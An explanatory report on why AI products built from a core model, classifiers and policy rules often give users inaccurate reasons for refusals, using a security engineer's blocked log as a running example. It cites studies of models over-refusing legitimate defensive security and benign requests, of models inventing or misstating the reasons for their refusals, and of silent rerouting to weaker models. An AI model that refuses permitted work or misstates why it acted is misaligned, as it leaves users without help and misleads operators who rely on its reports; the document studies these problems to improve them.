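# Giving Accurate Reasons for Refusals in AI Systems Built from Several Components

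## How an AI system made of several components refuses a request

Most AI assistants that companies offer to customers or staff are composite systems, in which a language model, called the core model, writes the answers and other components can allow, change or stop them. Some of these components are classifiers, separate programs that score a request or an answer for a kind of content, such as violence or cyberattacks, and flag it when the score passes a threshold. Others are policy rules, which are fixed instructions such as a banned topic or an account limit. Usually one company, the provider, supplies the core model and its safeguards, and another, the operator, builds a product on that model and may add its own rules.

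A refusal is any outcome in which such a system withholds what the user asked for, whichever component caused it. The operative reason is the component that produced the refusal and the ground on which it did so. The stated reason is the explanation the product gives the user. The two can easily differ, because the component that stops a request often has no part in wording the reply, and because the reply tends to use "I", as though a single agent had read the request and decided to refuse it.

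For example, a security engineer notices odd traffic in her server's log, pastes part of the log into a software company's support assistant, and asks what it means. The log contains attack strings, which are pieces of text that an intruder sent in the hope that the server would run them as commands. An input classifier scores her message 0.83 for cyberattack content, above the threshold of 0.80, so the system blocks the message before it reaches the core model. The engineer sees only the reply "I can't help with harmful activities".

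### The path of one request

The engineer's message first goes through an account check. This component uses the account's plan, verified identity and recent activity, and may not use the message itself. OpenAI explains on a help page that a series of requests its systems rate as risky in cybersecurity or biology can lead to extra checks on every request from that account, whatever the subject. A user can also lose access because of someone else's conduct. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious traffic may lead to a whole organisation temporarily losing access if the operator has not given each end user a separate identifier.

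The provider writes most of these rules, which can loosen controls as well as tighten them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers, offers qualifying security professionals access to Claude models with fewer blocking classifiers. Anthropic reviews applicants for the most restricted tier together with the US government. Under such rules, two people can send the same log and get different results. The engineer has no special status and no history of flags, so her message passes.

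The input classifier comes next. It receives the text of the request and sometimes nothing more. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that processes each prompt without the rest of the conversation. The paper mentions this to explain why some attacks get through, but missing context can also make legitimate requests look harmful. If the engineer had explained two messages earlier that she was investigating a break-in, a classifier built this way would score the log without that fact. Even a careful reader might not be able to tell from the text whether a request is harmful. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which could be routine defence or the first step of a breach.

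The provider usually trains the classifier used at this stage, but others may help set the rule by choosing the threshold at which it blocks content. Google's *Safety settings* lets developers who build on the Gemini models set a threshold for each category of content, but they can't change its child safety protections. Slack, the workplace messaging service, runs its own guardrails on top of those in the language models it uses, and lets workspace administrators choose one of three filter levels. Administrators may choose a level to comply with regional regulation or to stop the filter from blocking legitimate searches for security information.

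AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes what happens when the input check flags a request in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from many providers. Bedrock discards the core model's inference and returns a blocked message that the operator configured beforehand. In the running example, that message is "I can't help with harmful activities". Somebody wrote it before the engineer opened the chat, without knowing what was in her log.

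If the log had scored 0.79, it would have gone on to the core model, along with the operator's instructions. These are text that the operator places before the conversation, such as an order to discuss only the company's own products. They take effect only when the core model applies them, so the model itself writes any refusal based on them. Operators can also enforce rules outside the model. Bedrock's guardrails, for example, include lists of denied topics and words. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns developers that one kind of block, aimed at requests for the model's internal reasoning, can be caused by wording in the operator's instructions or in a tool's description. In that case, the user is refused because of text that she did not write and cannot see.

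The core model receives the conversation, the operator's instructions and the new message, which is more than any classifier described so far receives. Its tendency to refuse comes from the provider's training. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined how that training treats people in the engineer's line of work. They collected 2,390 messages that student teams had sent to language models while defending live systems in a US national competition, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 30.5% of messages with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 21.8% of messages in which the student claimed authorisation, compared with 11.6% of those without such a claim.

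Those models are old by now, and the researchers identified refusals by matching phrases in the replies, counting vague answers as well as outright denials. They recorded no refusals in log analysis, which is their most useful result for the running example. This is weak evidence about current models, but it gives some reason to think that the core model would have answered the engineer if it had received her question.

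An output classifier then checks the answer, and it could block an explanation of attack strings even though the question had passed. Filters can also block answers for reasons other than harm. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers Gemini on Google's cloud platform, these reasons include that an answer contains personal data or may recite existing source material. The filter that blocks an answer removes its text and gives the model no feedback. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists two milder alternatives to blocking: masking personal details with tags, and recording a detection without acting on it.

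Routing is the component that decides which model serves a request, either at the start or after a classifier flags it. When a classifier declines a request, Anthropic's interface can retry it on another Claude model, and for about an hour afterwards it may send later turns of the conversation straight to that model. Anthropic recommends a replacement model for each category of flag, or the operator can name its own. If the support assistant had used this arrangement, the engineer might have got her explanation from a different model than the one the company normally uses.

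### Refusals, reroutings and faults

From the engineer's chair, several quite different events can look like "the assistant didn't help".

| Outcome | What happens | The same event in the log example |
|---|---|---|
| Model-generated refusal | The core model receives the request and writes a refusal as its answer | The core model reads the log and declines to explain it |
| Block | A component other than the core model causes the refusal | The input classifier stops the log at 0.83 |
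| Fallback | The system passes a flagged request to another, usually less capable, model | A weaker model explains the log |
| Hidden degradation | The system deliberately gives a worse answer without telling the user | The engineer gets a thin explanation and takes it for the assistant's best |
| Technical error | A component fails or runs out of capacity, without any judgement on the content | The classifier times out and no explanation arrives |

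Blocks and model-generated refusals are the easiest to confuse, and product design often makes them harder to tell apart. Slack delivers most of its guardrail interventions as AI-generated replies. In Turbot's cloud-management software, the documentation for the setting *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings > Blocked Input Messaging* gives the sample message "Sorry, the model cannot answer this question" for input that a guardrail stopped before it reached the model.

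Operators lose time when they cannot tell which component refused a request. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, reported on a Microsoft support forum that his application kept refusing harmless requests, such as booking a medical appointment, after he had turned the violence and self-harm filters down to their lowest blocking level. His report does not establish the cause. If the core model was writing the refusals, changing the filter settings would not have stopped them, and he could not have known this from the refusal message.

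A fallback becomes hidden degradation when users aren't told about it. OpenAI came close to this early in 2026, when it began rerouting traffic that its monitors rated as high-risk from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* described the practice, and the API's request logs showed which model had responded. At first, though, only a test version of one client displayed a message about the rerouting. The other clients were due to follow within days, but until then their users could get the weaker model's answer without any on-screen notice. OpenAI's help page now describes a newer arrangement in which the user can either wait for an additional check or retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI promises not to switch models silently through that control.

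A vague reply is hidden degradation only if someone arranged for it to be worse. Campbell and colleagues counted replies with only generic guidance as "degraded assistance", but such replies can come from an over-cautious core model or a poor one.

Technical errors can be mistaken for deliberate blocks because some systems reject a request when a check cannot run. Redpanda's gateway software, which sits between applications and models, does this, while Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that requests go through unfiltered if the filter is down. An engineer using a gateway like Redpanda's could therefore see a refusal even though no component had decided that the request should be refused. Blocks can also be mistaken for technical errors. Microsoft's service and Google's Gemini API report a blocked prompt as an error, whereas Anthropic returns a classifier refusal as a normal,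 successful response. An operator who shows "something went wrong" for every error will present some blocks as technical faults.

### Five tests of accuracy

A stated reason is accurate if it gets five things right: the component, the ground, the strength, the scope, and what the reader will infer from it. The engineer's message gets all five wrong. Leaving one out is a different defect, discussed below.

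The reason given for a refusal must not attribute the decision to a component that did not make it. If an input classifier blocks an engineer's request before the core model can decide anything, "I can't help" wrongly implies that the assistant declined. The engineer may then argue with the assistant, when the useful remedy would be to change the filter setting or report a false positive (a harmless request that the classifier flagged).

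The **ground** of a refusal is the rule or finding that led to it. In the example, the ground is that the text resembled cyberattack content closely enough to pass a threshold. "Harmful activities" misdescribes this ground, since the engineer asked for an explanation of a record and proposed no activity. The provider's own rules may well have allowed her request. Anthropic, for example, lists the triage of security alerts among the uses open to everybody, and reading a suspicious log is similar. In other cases, citing harm would be plainly false. For example, one of Anthropic's refusal categories covers requests that could help develop competing AI models, which the company restricts under its commercial terms.

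A score of 0.83 supports the claim that a request was flagged, but not the stronger claim that it is harmful. If the score were a calibrated probability of harm, about 17 of every 100 requests that received it would be harmless. If it is not calibrated, the share of harmless requests cannot be inferred from the score. The score also does not measure how severe the harm would be. Google says that the Gemini API blocks content based on the probability that it is unsafe, not its severity.

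Classifiers sometimes flag harmless prompts with high confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a test on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, an attack that tries to override a model's instructions. Among prompts with three such words, the classifier Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged four, or 3.54%, with an average confidence of 77.55%. Another classifier, WildGuard, wrongly flagged only one of the prompts with two such words, with 99.44% confidence. The counts are tiny and the prompts are not server logs, so the test gives no error rate for the engineer's case, but it shows that a score of 0.83 on a harmless message would not be strange. OpenAI is more careful than the example, saying that seeing one of its safety notices "does not, by itself, mean" that the company has found a violation. Product text is often less careful. A sample response in Infor's *Use Bedrock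 Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*, written for developers who use its business software, describes a guardrail flag as "Blocked due to policy violation."

The scope of a refusal can be one message, a conversation or an account. The engineer's refusal covered one message, and a shorter extract from the same log might have scored below 0.80. But the sentence on her screen reads like a standing rule, so she may well conclude that the assistant does not do log analysis. A notice can also understate the scope. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the offending turn, or clear the history, after a classifier has stopped a response, because otherwise later messages in the same context will also be refused. A notice that read "this message was blocked" would then mislead a user whose next message was harmless but was also refused. Where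 OpenAI's account-level checks apply, the scope is wider still, and rewording the message would not lift them.

**No false implication.** "I can't help with harmful activities" may be literally true of the support assistant, which presumably does decline such requests. As a reply to this request, however, it implies that the engineer was engaged in a harmful activity and that the system assessed her purpose, when the classifier had only her text. This test has to be separate from the other four because a message made up entirely of true statements can still imply something false.

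A refusal message can be accurate without being complete. Suppose the engineer had read: "An automated filter flagged this message as possible cyberattack content, so the assistant did not receive it." That message passes every test, although it leaves out the score, the threshold, the maker of the filter and any advice on what to do next. A provider may have good or bad reasons for leaving these out. One of Google's codes for explaining a blocked prompt means only that the reason is unspecified, and a message based on it would be accurate but tell the user almost nothing. Adding detail also does not correct a false claim. If the original message had included "score 0.83", it would have been more specific but would still have made the same false accusation.

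Politeness is a third quality, and it can hide an inaccurate reason. "I'm so sorry, I'd love to help, but I have to steer clear of anything harmful" is warmer than the original message but gives the same wrong reason. The accurate explanation would be "Stopped by an automated filter", even though it is curt.

### Who needs the reason

The user needs the refusal message to decide whether to rephrase, wait, apply for verified access, contest the decision or go elsewhere. The message is also her evidence if she complains. OpenAI asks people who report repeated blocks of benign work to send the exact safety message they received, along with the model, the time and any request ID. If the message gives the wrong cause, her complaint will start from a mistaken account of why she was refused.

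An operator needs to know which component to adjust. In the log example, the software company could raise the threshold, ask the provider about the classifier or rewrite its own instructions, and only the operative reason shows which of these would have helped the engineer. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* lists the layers that can block an operator's requests, including the model's training, the provider's usage policy and the platform's own protections. It adds that these layers also block legitimate professionals, such as police analysts who review threats and health workers who process notes on a crisis. Some policy restrictions allow exceptions and others are absolute, so an operator who misidentifies the layer responsible may spend weeks tuning a product that the provider's terms forbid.

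Auditors review refusals in bulk. They compare the explanations users read with the decision record, the stored log of which components ran on a request and what each decided. They are less concerned with one badly explained refusal than with a template that misdescribes thousands. Regulators check whether the company gave the person the explanation the law requires. In the European Union, for example, a hosting service must give a statement of reasons to a user whose content it restricts.

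## Judging whether the model's own account of a refusal can be used

The easiest way for a user to learn why a product refused her request is to ask it. In the log example, the engineer might type "Why did you refuse?" Her question contains no attack strings, so it passes the input classifier and reaches the core model, which will usually write a fluent answer. The operator has to decide whether that answer can serve as the stated reason.

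### How one voice misleads

The core model never received the log, because the classifier blocked it first. What the model receives now depends on how the operator stores conversations. Some operators follow Anthropic's advice to remove the blocked turn or clear the history, so the model gets the question "Why did you refuse?" with no log or refusal before it. Others keep both the log and the fixed reply, so the model reads "I can't help with harmful activities" as its own earlier turn. It can then easily give a plausible reason, such as "the log contained commands that an attacker could run", which may be close to the classifier's ground. But the model would probably have given much the same reason if an account check had caused the block, because nothing in its context shows which check did.

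Fixed text in the first person misleads even when nobody asks a follow-up question. In one of Anthropic's examples of a classifier refusal, the response has no content and zero output tokens, so the model wrote nothing. The response still includes the role "assistant", a model name and a ready-made explanation, "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." An operator who shows that explanation in the chat window makes it look like the model's own. Classifiers can also stop an answer after the model has begun writing it. "I can't help" is then false, because the model was helping until the classifier stopped it.

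Anthropic's developer documentation contains a small example of the problem. In March 2026, its page on stop reasons in the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building programs that run Claude, had sample code that printed "The model declined this request." whenever a response ended with the stop reason "refusal". But the company's guide to streaming refusals attributes that stop reason to classifiers and separately lists refusals that the model itself writes as ordinary text. If both pages are right, the sample prints this message when a classifier has acted, not when the model has declined. Developers copy such samples, and HexDocs' *Handling Stop Reasons*, which documents a third-party toolkit, had the same sentence in June 2026.

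Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, whose samples use the newer Claude Opus 5.5, describes the event as Claude declining to respond, but its next sentence attributes the stop reason to safety classifiers. Its sample code prints "Claude was unable to process this request", which presents a block as an inability. Anthropic uses better wording elsewhere. Its *fable 5 fallback billing guide* calls the same event "a classifier block", and a second sample on the Agent SDK page prints "Request was declined. Please revise your prompt.", which doesn't say who declined.

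A single voice can also make a refusal seem to have a different reason from its real one. When a classifier enforces Anthropic's commercial limit on help with competing AI models, "I won't help with something harmful" would make a contractual limit look like a moral judgement of the user. "I'm not able to do that" would make it look like a lack of skill, though the core model might have done the task well. Anthropic counts its classifiers for frontier model development and distillation (training one model on another's answers) as safety classifiers, alongside the one for biology. It may have safety reasons for them, so an operator would do better to name the category than to guess at the motive.

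### What the core model can know

A core model works from what it learned in training and from its context, the text it receives with each request. Most of the information needed to explain a refusal accurately is in neither.

| Fact about the refusal | Does the core model have it? |
|---|---|
| The user's request | Only if it reached the model and the operator kept it in the history |
| The operator's instructions | Yes, as text, though the model may misapply them |
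| An earlier refusal in the conversation | It has the words, but another component may have written them |
| The provider's published policies | Roughly, from training, and perhaps in an old version |
| A classifier's score and threshold | No |
| The result of an account check | No |
| The removal of its answer by an output filter | No, unless the filter reports back |
| The routing of an earlier turn to another model | No |

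The operator can change any "no" to a "yes" by writing the missing fact into the model's context. Using a more capable model doesn't supply these facts, because they are in other programs. A more capable model might guess better, since it may have learned that products like this one use filters, but the user can't tell a good guess from a report of what happened.

### The reasons models give

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, counted the reasons models give when they refuse. They sent 200 harmful prompts, covering 14 categories of harm, to each of 16 models from six families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama. They took 132 of the prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test set of harmful requests, and 68 from a public collection of real chats. The models complied fully with 17% of the requests and partly with 4%. In another 2% of cases, an API error indicated that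 a safety filter had blocked the request. The remaining 77% of responses were messages that did not do what the prompt asked, and the researchers sorted these by the reason each one gave.

| Rationale | What the reply offers as a reason | Share of refusals | Who appears responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The request is harmful, improper or illegal | 70% | The user |
| None | No substantive reason | 23% | Left open |
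| Policy | Rules, guidelines or training that limit the model | 6% | An outside authority |
| Inability | A missing tool, missing knowledge or the lack of a body | 1% | The model |

The models differed widely in how often they gave reasons for refusing. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, Llama 3.1 8B in 77%, and Llama 3.1 70B in 68%. These last three models were older than the others and often used a template. When the researchers switched on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode, the share of its refusals that gave no reason fell from 18% to 9%, and the share that gave an ethical reason rose from 75% to 83%. The other models they tested with and without reasoning showed no consistent shift.

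All 16 models received the same prompts, so the spread suggests that a model's training in how to phrase a refusal strongly affects which reason it gives. The spread doesn't prove this, because the models refused different subsets of the prompts, possibly on different grounds.

Li and colleagues coded the reasons the models gave but did not test whether they were true. Two of the researchers agreed perfectly on the rationale in a validation set of 100 responses, and GPT-5.5, which coded the full set, matched the human labels for 72 of 77 refusals. This agreement shows that a reader can reliably tell an ethical reason from a policy reason, but not whether the stated reason caused the refusal. A model could refuse because of a provider's rule but write that the request was immoral, and the reply would be coded as ethical. The researchers note that the two categories overlap, because ethical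 values shape safety policies.

The researchers identify a cause other than the model only for the filter errors (2%, about 64 responses). They describe these as an extremely bare kind of refusal, outside the model's voice, and exclude them from the analysis. The share could be very different in a consumer product, since the researchers accessed the models through an API service and not through products with an operator's own filters. The coders had only the text, so they could also have counted a filter's response as a model refusal if it was a polite sentence instead of an error.

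### Whether a model can report its own causes

When the core model received the request and wrote the refusal, it is the right component to ask, but its explanation might still not match what happened inside it.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) distinguishes accurate self-reports from grounded ones. A report is grounded if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. To test for this, Lindsey recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, while it prepared to write about a particular word. Lindsey subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern representing that concept, then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the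 injection before mentioning the word and then named the concept correctly.

At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with an injected thought, and it reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without one. Self-reports can therefore sometimes be grounded, but Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm". Opus 4.1 is several generations old, and Lindsey leaves open the possibility that the ability will grow in more capable models.

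Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles what happens when an operator stores a filter's text as the assistant's turn. The model read a sentence and was asked for the word that came to mind, but the experimenter forced its answer to be a random word, such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say this, the model usually answered that the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but injected the concept of bread into the activations for the sentence, before the forced answer. Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended and made up an explanation for why it had come to mind. Injecting the concept after the forced answer had no similar effect, so the model was drawing on its earlier internal state, not just rereading the conversation.

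A model might mistake a stored refusal for its own in the same way. A log full of attack strings already brings the ideas of attack and harm into the model's activations, and "I can't help with harmful activities" follows naturally from them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, detected inserted text that opposed its preferences in only 9–35% of cases, with no false alarms. The main cue was a mismatch in style, and a stock refusal differs little from an assistant's usual style.

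Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on large open-source models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify it, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". By analogy, a model might correctly report that something led it to refuse and then give the most familiar reason, which would be an ethical one by Li and colleagues' count. This is a conjecture, since neither paper tested explanations of refusals.

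*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested whether four models could predict their own refusals. Each model was shown 300 requests, in several wordings each, and predicted whether it would refuse them. It then received each request in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% on requests that a model refused only some of the time. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy for Sonnet 4.5, which was right in 98.3% of its highest-confidence predictions. It was a poor guide for GPT-5.2, which made 80% of its errors with the highest confidence.

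Gondil also separated a model's ability to tell the two outcomes apart from its tendency to predict one of them. The measure of ability is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where a hit is a refusal that the model predicted, a false alarm is a predicted refusal that did not happen, and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Llama's d′ of 3.29 was about the same as Sonnet 4.5's 3.25, but Llama was much less accurate because it predicted refusal too often, even for requests that it almost always answered. A model with that bias may be quick to accept that it refused something, whether or not it did.

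These results help with finding out whether a core model would have answered a blocked request. They help much less with finding the reason for a refusal, because the models predicted only whether they would refuse. A model can also predict correctly without introspecting. Lindsey cites work by Song and colleagues, who found that models predict the outputs of similar models well and have no advantage when predicting their own.

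In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested whether a stated reason affects the choice it is meant to explain. The models answered quiz questions by choosing among candidates with short profiles, then named a fact missing from a rejected candidate's profile. Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B rejected a film, citing the lack of any mention of the director's death in its profile. Once the profile included a date of death, the model chose that film and cited the new sentence.

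In three small open models, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length (odds ratio 3.57, interval 1.54 to 8.26). This suggests that the stated reasons had some influence. The effect did not recur in a second set of three models, though that test may have been too small to detect it. In a version with more candidates, even an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more when Rastogi put it in the profile the model had criticised than when it went elsewhere.

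Rastogi's pilot is more directly useful to an operator, although it studied quiz answers, not refusals. About 32% of the specific complaints were plainly false, because the profile contained the fact that the model had called missing. The models also gave a reason of this kind for 72.5% of items when asked, compared with 20.8% when not asked. Asking a model "Why did you refuse?" may likewise produce a reason that it would not otherwise have given.

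A model can also misstate why it refused when no other component was involved. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained small models on safety examples in different formats. When the examples gave a stock refusal and then a rationale, a Llama 3.1 8B model refused to answer "How do I blow up a balloon?", saying its answer could cause harm. When the examples contained only the rationales, the model explained how to inflate a balloon. Removing the stock refusals also raised its rate of full answers from 39% to 71% on a test set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Its compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. The balloon refusal therefore probably came from the words "blow up" and a learned refusal formula, and the potential harm the model cited was a poor explanation for it.

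The reasoning that some models write before they answer deserves more trust than an explanation produced afterwards. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that this reasoning causally influences whether a model refuses. To find where the decision forms, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model complete it ten times from each point. They ran this test on prompts where the reasoning was clearly the main influence on the outcome, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. Written reasoning can also be incomplete. Rastogi's review describes a study by Turpin and colleagues in which models' reasoning left out an influence that had changed the answer.

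A refusal may not always have a single reason to report. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that different kinds of refusal have distinct internal patterns as well as a shared core, and that the differences mostly affect how a model refuses, not whether it does. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly describes refusal as "a shared commitment subsequently specified in type-specific ways". If that is right, the process that produces the words "because it is harmful" may not be the one that made the model refuse.

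### One product and one voice

An operator might reply that this argument reads too much into the word "I", which just refers to the product. The user deals with one product under one name, and one company is legally and commercially responsible for it. She did not choose the classifier and cannot bargain with it. Naming the classifier could even help the company avoid responsibility, as when a clerk blames the computer, even though the company chose the classifier and somebody set its threshold.

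Much of this is right, and "this service declined your request" is consistent with all of it. The sentence refers to one product, leaves the responsibility with the company, and is true whichever component acted. "I decided not to help" adds the claim that the assistant considered the request and judged it. If the core model would have explained the log, that claim would be false.

The difference also affects whom the user tries to persuade. When a bank employee reads a loan refusal from a screen and tells the customer that the bank has declined the application, few customers would spend an hour trying to change the employee's mind. The core model is in the same position as the employee, because it could not lift the block even if it agreed with everything the engineer wrote.

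The worry about blame is partly justified, since "a filter blocked this" can sound as if nobody was responsible. Saying "our filter blocked this" solves that problem. The assistant can also keep a consistent first-person voice and still attribute the decision correctly, as in "This service's filter stopped your message before it reached me." It is unclear how many users take "I decided" literally. Li and colleagues analysed only what models wrote, not how people read it.

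### When to use the model's account

An operator may use the model's account if the decision record shows that the core model received the request and wrote the refusal itself, and that no other component changed the reply. Even then, the product should present the account as the reason the model gave, because the experiments don't support a stronger claim. A reason given in the original refusal, or in the reasoning before it, is better evidence than an answer to a later "why?". If the reason refers to something in the context, such as an instruction from the operator, the operator should check that it is there, because such claims can be wrong quite often, according to Rastogi's figures.

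If any other component blocked, changed or rerouted the request, the core model must have the relevant part of the decision record before it explains anything. That part should identify the component, the category of the flag and whether the model received the request. It should also mark any fixed text in the history as written by another component, because the model may otherwise treat that text as its own. The model should then only put the record into words. Operators can check this using Lindsey's idea of grounding. If they change the component named in the record, the explanation should change with it. An operator who can't supply the record should show a fixed, accurate message instead of having the model explain the refusal.

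When the record is missing or does not settle the question, the model should say that it does not know. This will happen even in well-built products. For example, the details that accompany a classifier refusal from Anthropic can be empty, and the company tells developers to treat this as a generic refusal. A user may also ask for more than any record contains. The engineer's record would show that the input classifier scored her log at 0.83, but not which strings raised the score or why. An accurate answer to her would be: "A filter on this service flagged your message as possible cyberattack content and stopped it before it reached me. I don't know what in the log caused that."

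## Recording which component stopped the request

The operator can give the engineer that answer only if its software stored the classifier's decision at the time. Reconstructing it later may be impossible. In *Responses API with MCP Tool attached to o3-deep-research is failed*, Muru S (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum what had set off a content filter during a long research task. A Microsoft moderator replied that the exact trigger "cannot be pinpointed after the fact". The operator's software therefore has to build its record from whatever the provider returns with the refusal.

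### What each provider returns

Anthropic's API returns the stop reason "refusal" when a classifier stops a request, ordinary text when the model itself refuses, and a 400 error when the input fails a validation check. An operator can count classifier refusals with a few lines of code, but has to read or classify the text to find the model's own refusals.

A classifier refusal also includes a stop_details object with a category and an explanation. Anthropic uses five categories, and the category determines whether the operator pays for a refusal that arrives before any output.

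| Category | Ground | Charge before any output (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | The request could enable cyber harm, such as malware | No |
| bio | The request could enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | The request could help develop competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | The request asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer | Yes |
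| general_harms | The request falls under another area of the usage policy | No |
| null | The refusal fits no named category | No |

Anthropic says it charges for these refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and that it does so in categories where it measures few false positives. The last column therefore gives a rough hint of how far to trust a flag. The engineer's category, cyber, is not on the charged list. That is a reason for caution about calling her message harmful, though it gives no error rate. If a classifier stops an answer partway, Anthropic charges for the input and the output already sent, whatever the category. A cyber refusal before any output is free, so an invoice can't replace a record.

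The explanation text can change, so Anthropic tells developers to display it and not to write programs that search it for keywords. An operator who shows it to users should store the exact wording, because a later refusal of the same kind may be worded differently. A null category is a normal value, and no category will arrive later to replace it. An operator who records "general_harms" instead is making up a reason for the refusal.

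Some refusals never reach the log because the operator's software doesn't detect them. A classifier refusal counts as a successful response, so it doesn't trigger alarms based on error rates, and a batch job lists the refused request as "succeeded". In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, a refused turn can have the stop reason type "end_turn", or its stop_details can be null. A program that checks only one of these fields will miss some refusals.

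OpenAI's error code cyber_policy is harder to interpret because it can mean either that OpenAI classified this request as suspicious or that it has suspended access because of earlier traffic. The code applies to models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI describes the request-level check only for organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement that restricts what OpenAI stores. For other organisations, the code indicates suspended access. An organisation with zero data retention can't tell from the code alone which of the two happened, but a suspension is more likely if unrelated, harmless requests from the same user also fail. A response from an OpenAI model can also end as incomplete with the reason content_filter, which doesn't specify a category. This happened to Muru S on Microsoft's service.

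Microsoft's Azure service, which hosts models from OpenAI and other companies, returns more detail. A blocked prompt produces an error with the code 400, and a blocked answer has the finish reason content_filter. With annotations switched on, Azure lists the results for the prompt and the answer separately. For hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, the results include a severity level and whether the filter removed the content. For other checks, such as the one for prompt attacks, "detected" and "filtered" are separate values, because an operator can set a check to report content without blocking it. If the filter fails to run on an answer, the results contain the error content_filter_error, so the operator can record that the answer was not checked rather than that it passed.

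When Google's Gemini API blocks a request, it returns one of four error codes: safety, jailbreak, prohibited_content or blocklist. "Safety" covers both blocked inputs and blocked responses, while the others apply only to inputs. Google's cloud platform gives more detail about a blocked answer. SAFETY means an operator-configurable filter stopped the answer, SPII means a fixed filter found sensitive personal information, and RECITATION refers to the citation filter. The platform also returns probability and severity scores for each category of harm and marks the category that caused the block. In Google's example, the filter blocks an answer for dangerous content, which scores 0.95 for probability and 0.43 for severity.

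An operator can lose this detail by changing interfaces. An older version of Google's guide to the Gemini API described safety ratings for each answer, but the current version describes only an error code and a message.

The messages that come with these codes can be misleading about whether the filter blocked the prompt or the response. In Microsoft's example of a blocked prompt, the error message is "The response was filtered". In its example for the code "safety", Google advises the developer to modify the input and retry, although the filter may have blocked the response. An operator who shows users either message could give them the wrong cause.

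The table compares what the providers return. Its last row covers only the preset message in Amazon Bedrock, not any diagnostic data that Amazon gives the operator.

| Service | Is the component named? | Is the ground named? | Is the triggering text named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, as a classifier | One of five categories, or null | No |
| OpenAI, cyber_policy | No, the code covers a flagged request and suspended access | Only as cybersecurity | No |
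| Microsoft Azure | Yes, with separate results for prompt and answer | Category, often with severity | Rarely |
| Google, Gemini API | Partly, since "safety" covers input and response | A general code | No |
| Google, cloud platform | Yes, by type of filter, unless the code is unspecified or "other" | Category, with two scores | No |
| Amazon Bedrock, preset message | Only if the operator wrote it in | Only if the operator wrote it in | No |

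"Rarely" in the Azure row refers to two checks. One detects answers that match public source code, and Microsoft returns a link to a repository containing it. The other looks for statements that the user's documents don't support. It can return the start and end positions of the passage, but only when the operator has set it to report without blocking. Neither check would help the engineer find the string in her log that raised the score.

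### What to put in the record

A provider's response covers only that provider's components, and a product may use several providers. According to Skill Struck's *FAQ*, its chat service for schools sends each student's message through OpenAI's moderation tool before it reaches Claude, so the tool can reject a horror story that Claude accepts when a teacher tries it directly. Anthropic could not explain that refusal because its systems never received the message, and only the operator can record every component that handles a message.

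Here is a decision record for the engineer's request. The identifiers, time and version numbers are invented.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Request identifier | req-4471, with the classifier provider's identifier alongside |
| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:02:11 UTC |
| Scope of the refusal | One message |
| Text shown to the user | "I can't help with harmful activities" |
| Origin of that text | Operator's fixed template, version 3 |

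| Component | Version | Score | Threshold | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Rules 12 | None used | None used | Passed | Continued |
| Input classifier | Cyber-input 4.2 | 0.83 | 0.80 | Flagged as cyberattack content | Blocked |
| Core model | Assistant 9 | None | None | Never ran | None |
| Output classifier | Cyber-output 4.1 | None | None | Never ran | None |
| Fallback routing | Not set up | None | None | Never ran | None |

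An auditor can see from the record that the input classifier stopped the request and the core model never ran, and can check the message shown to the engineer against the classifier's verdict.

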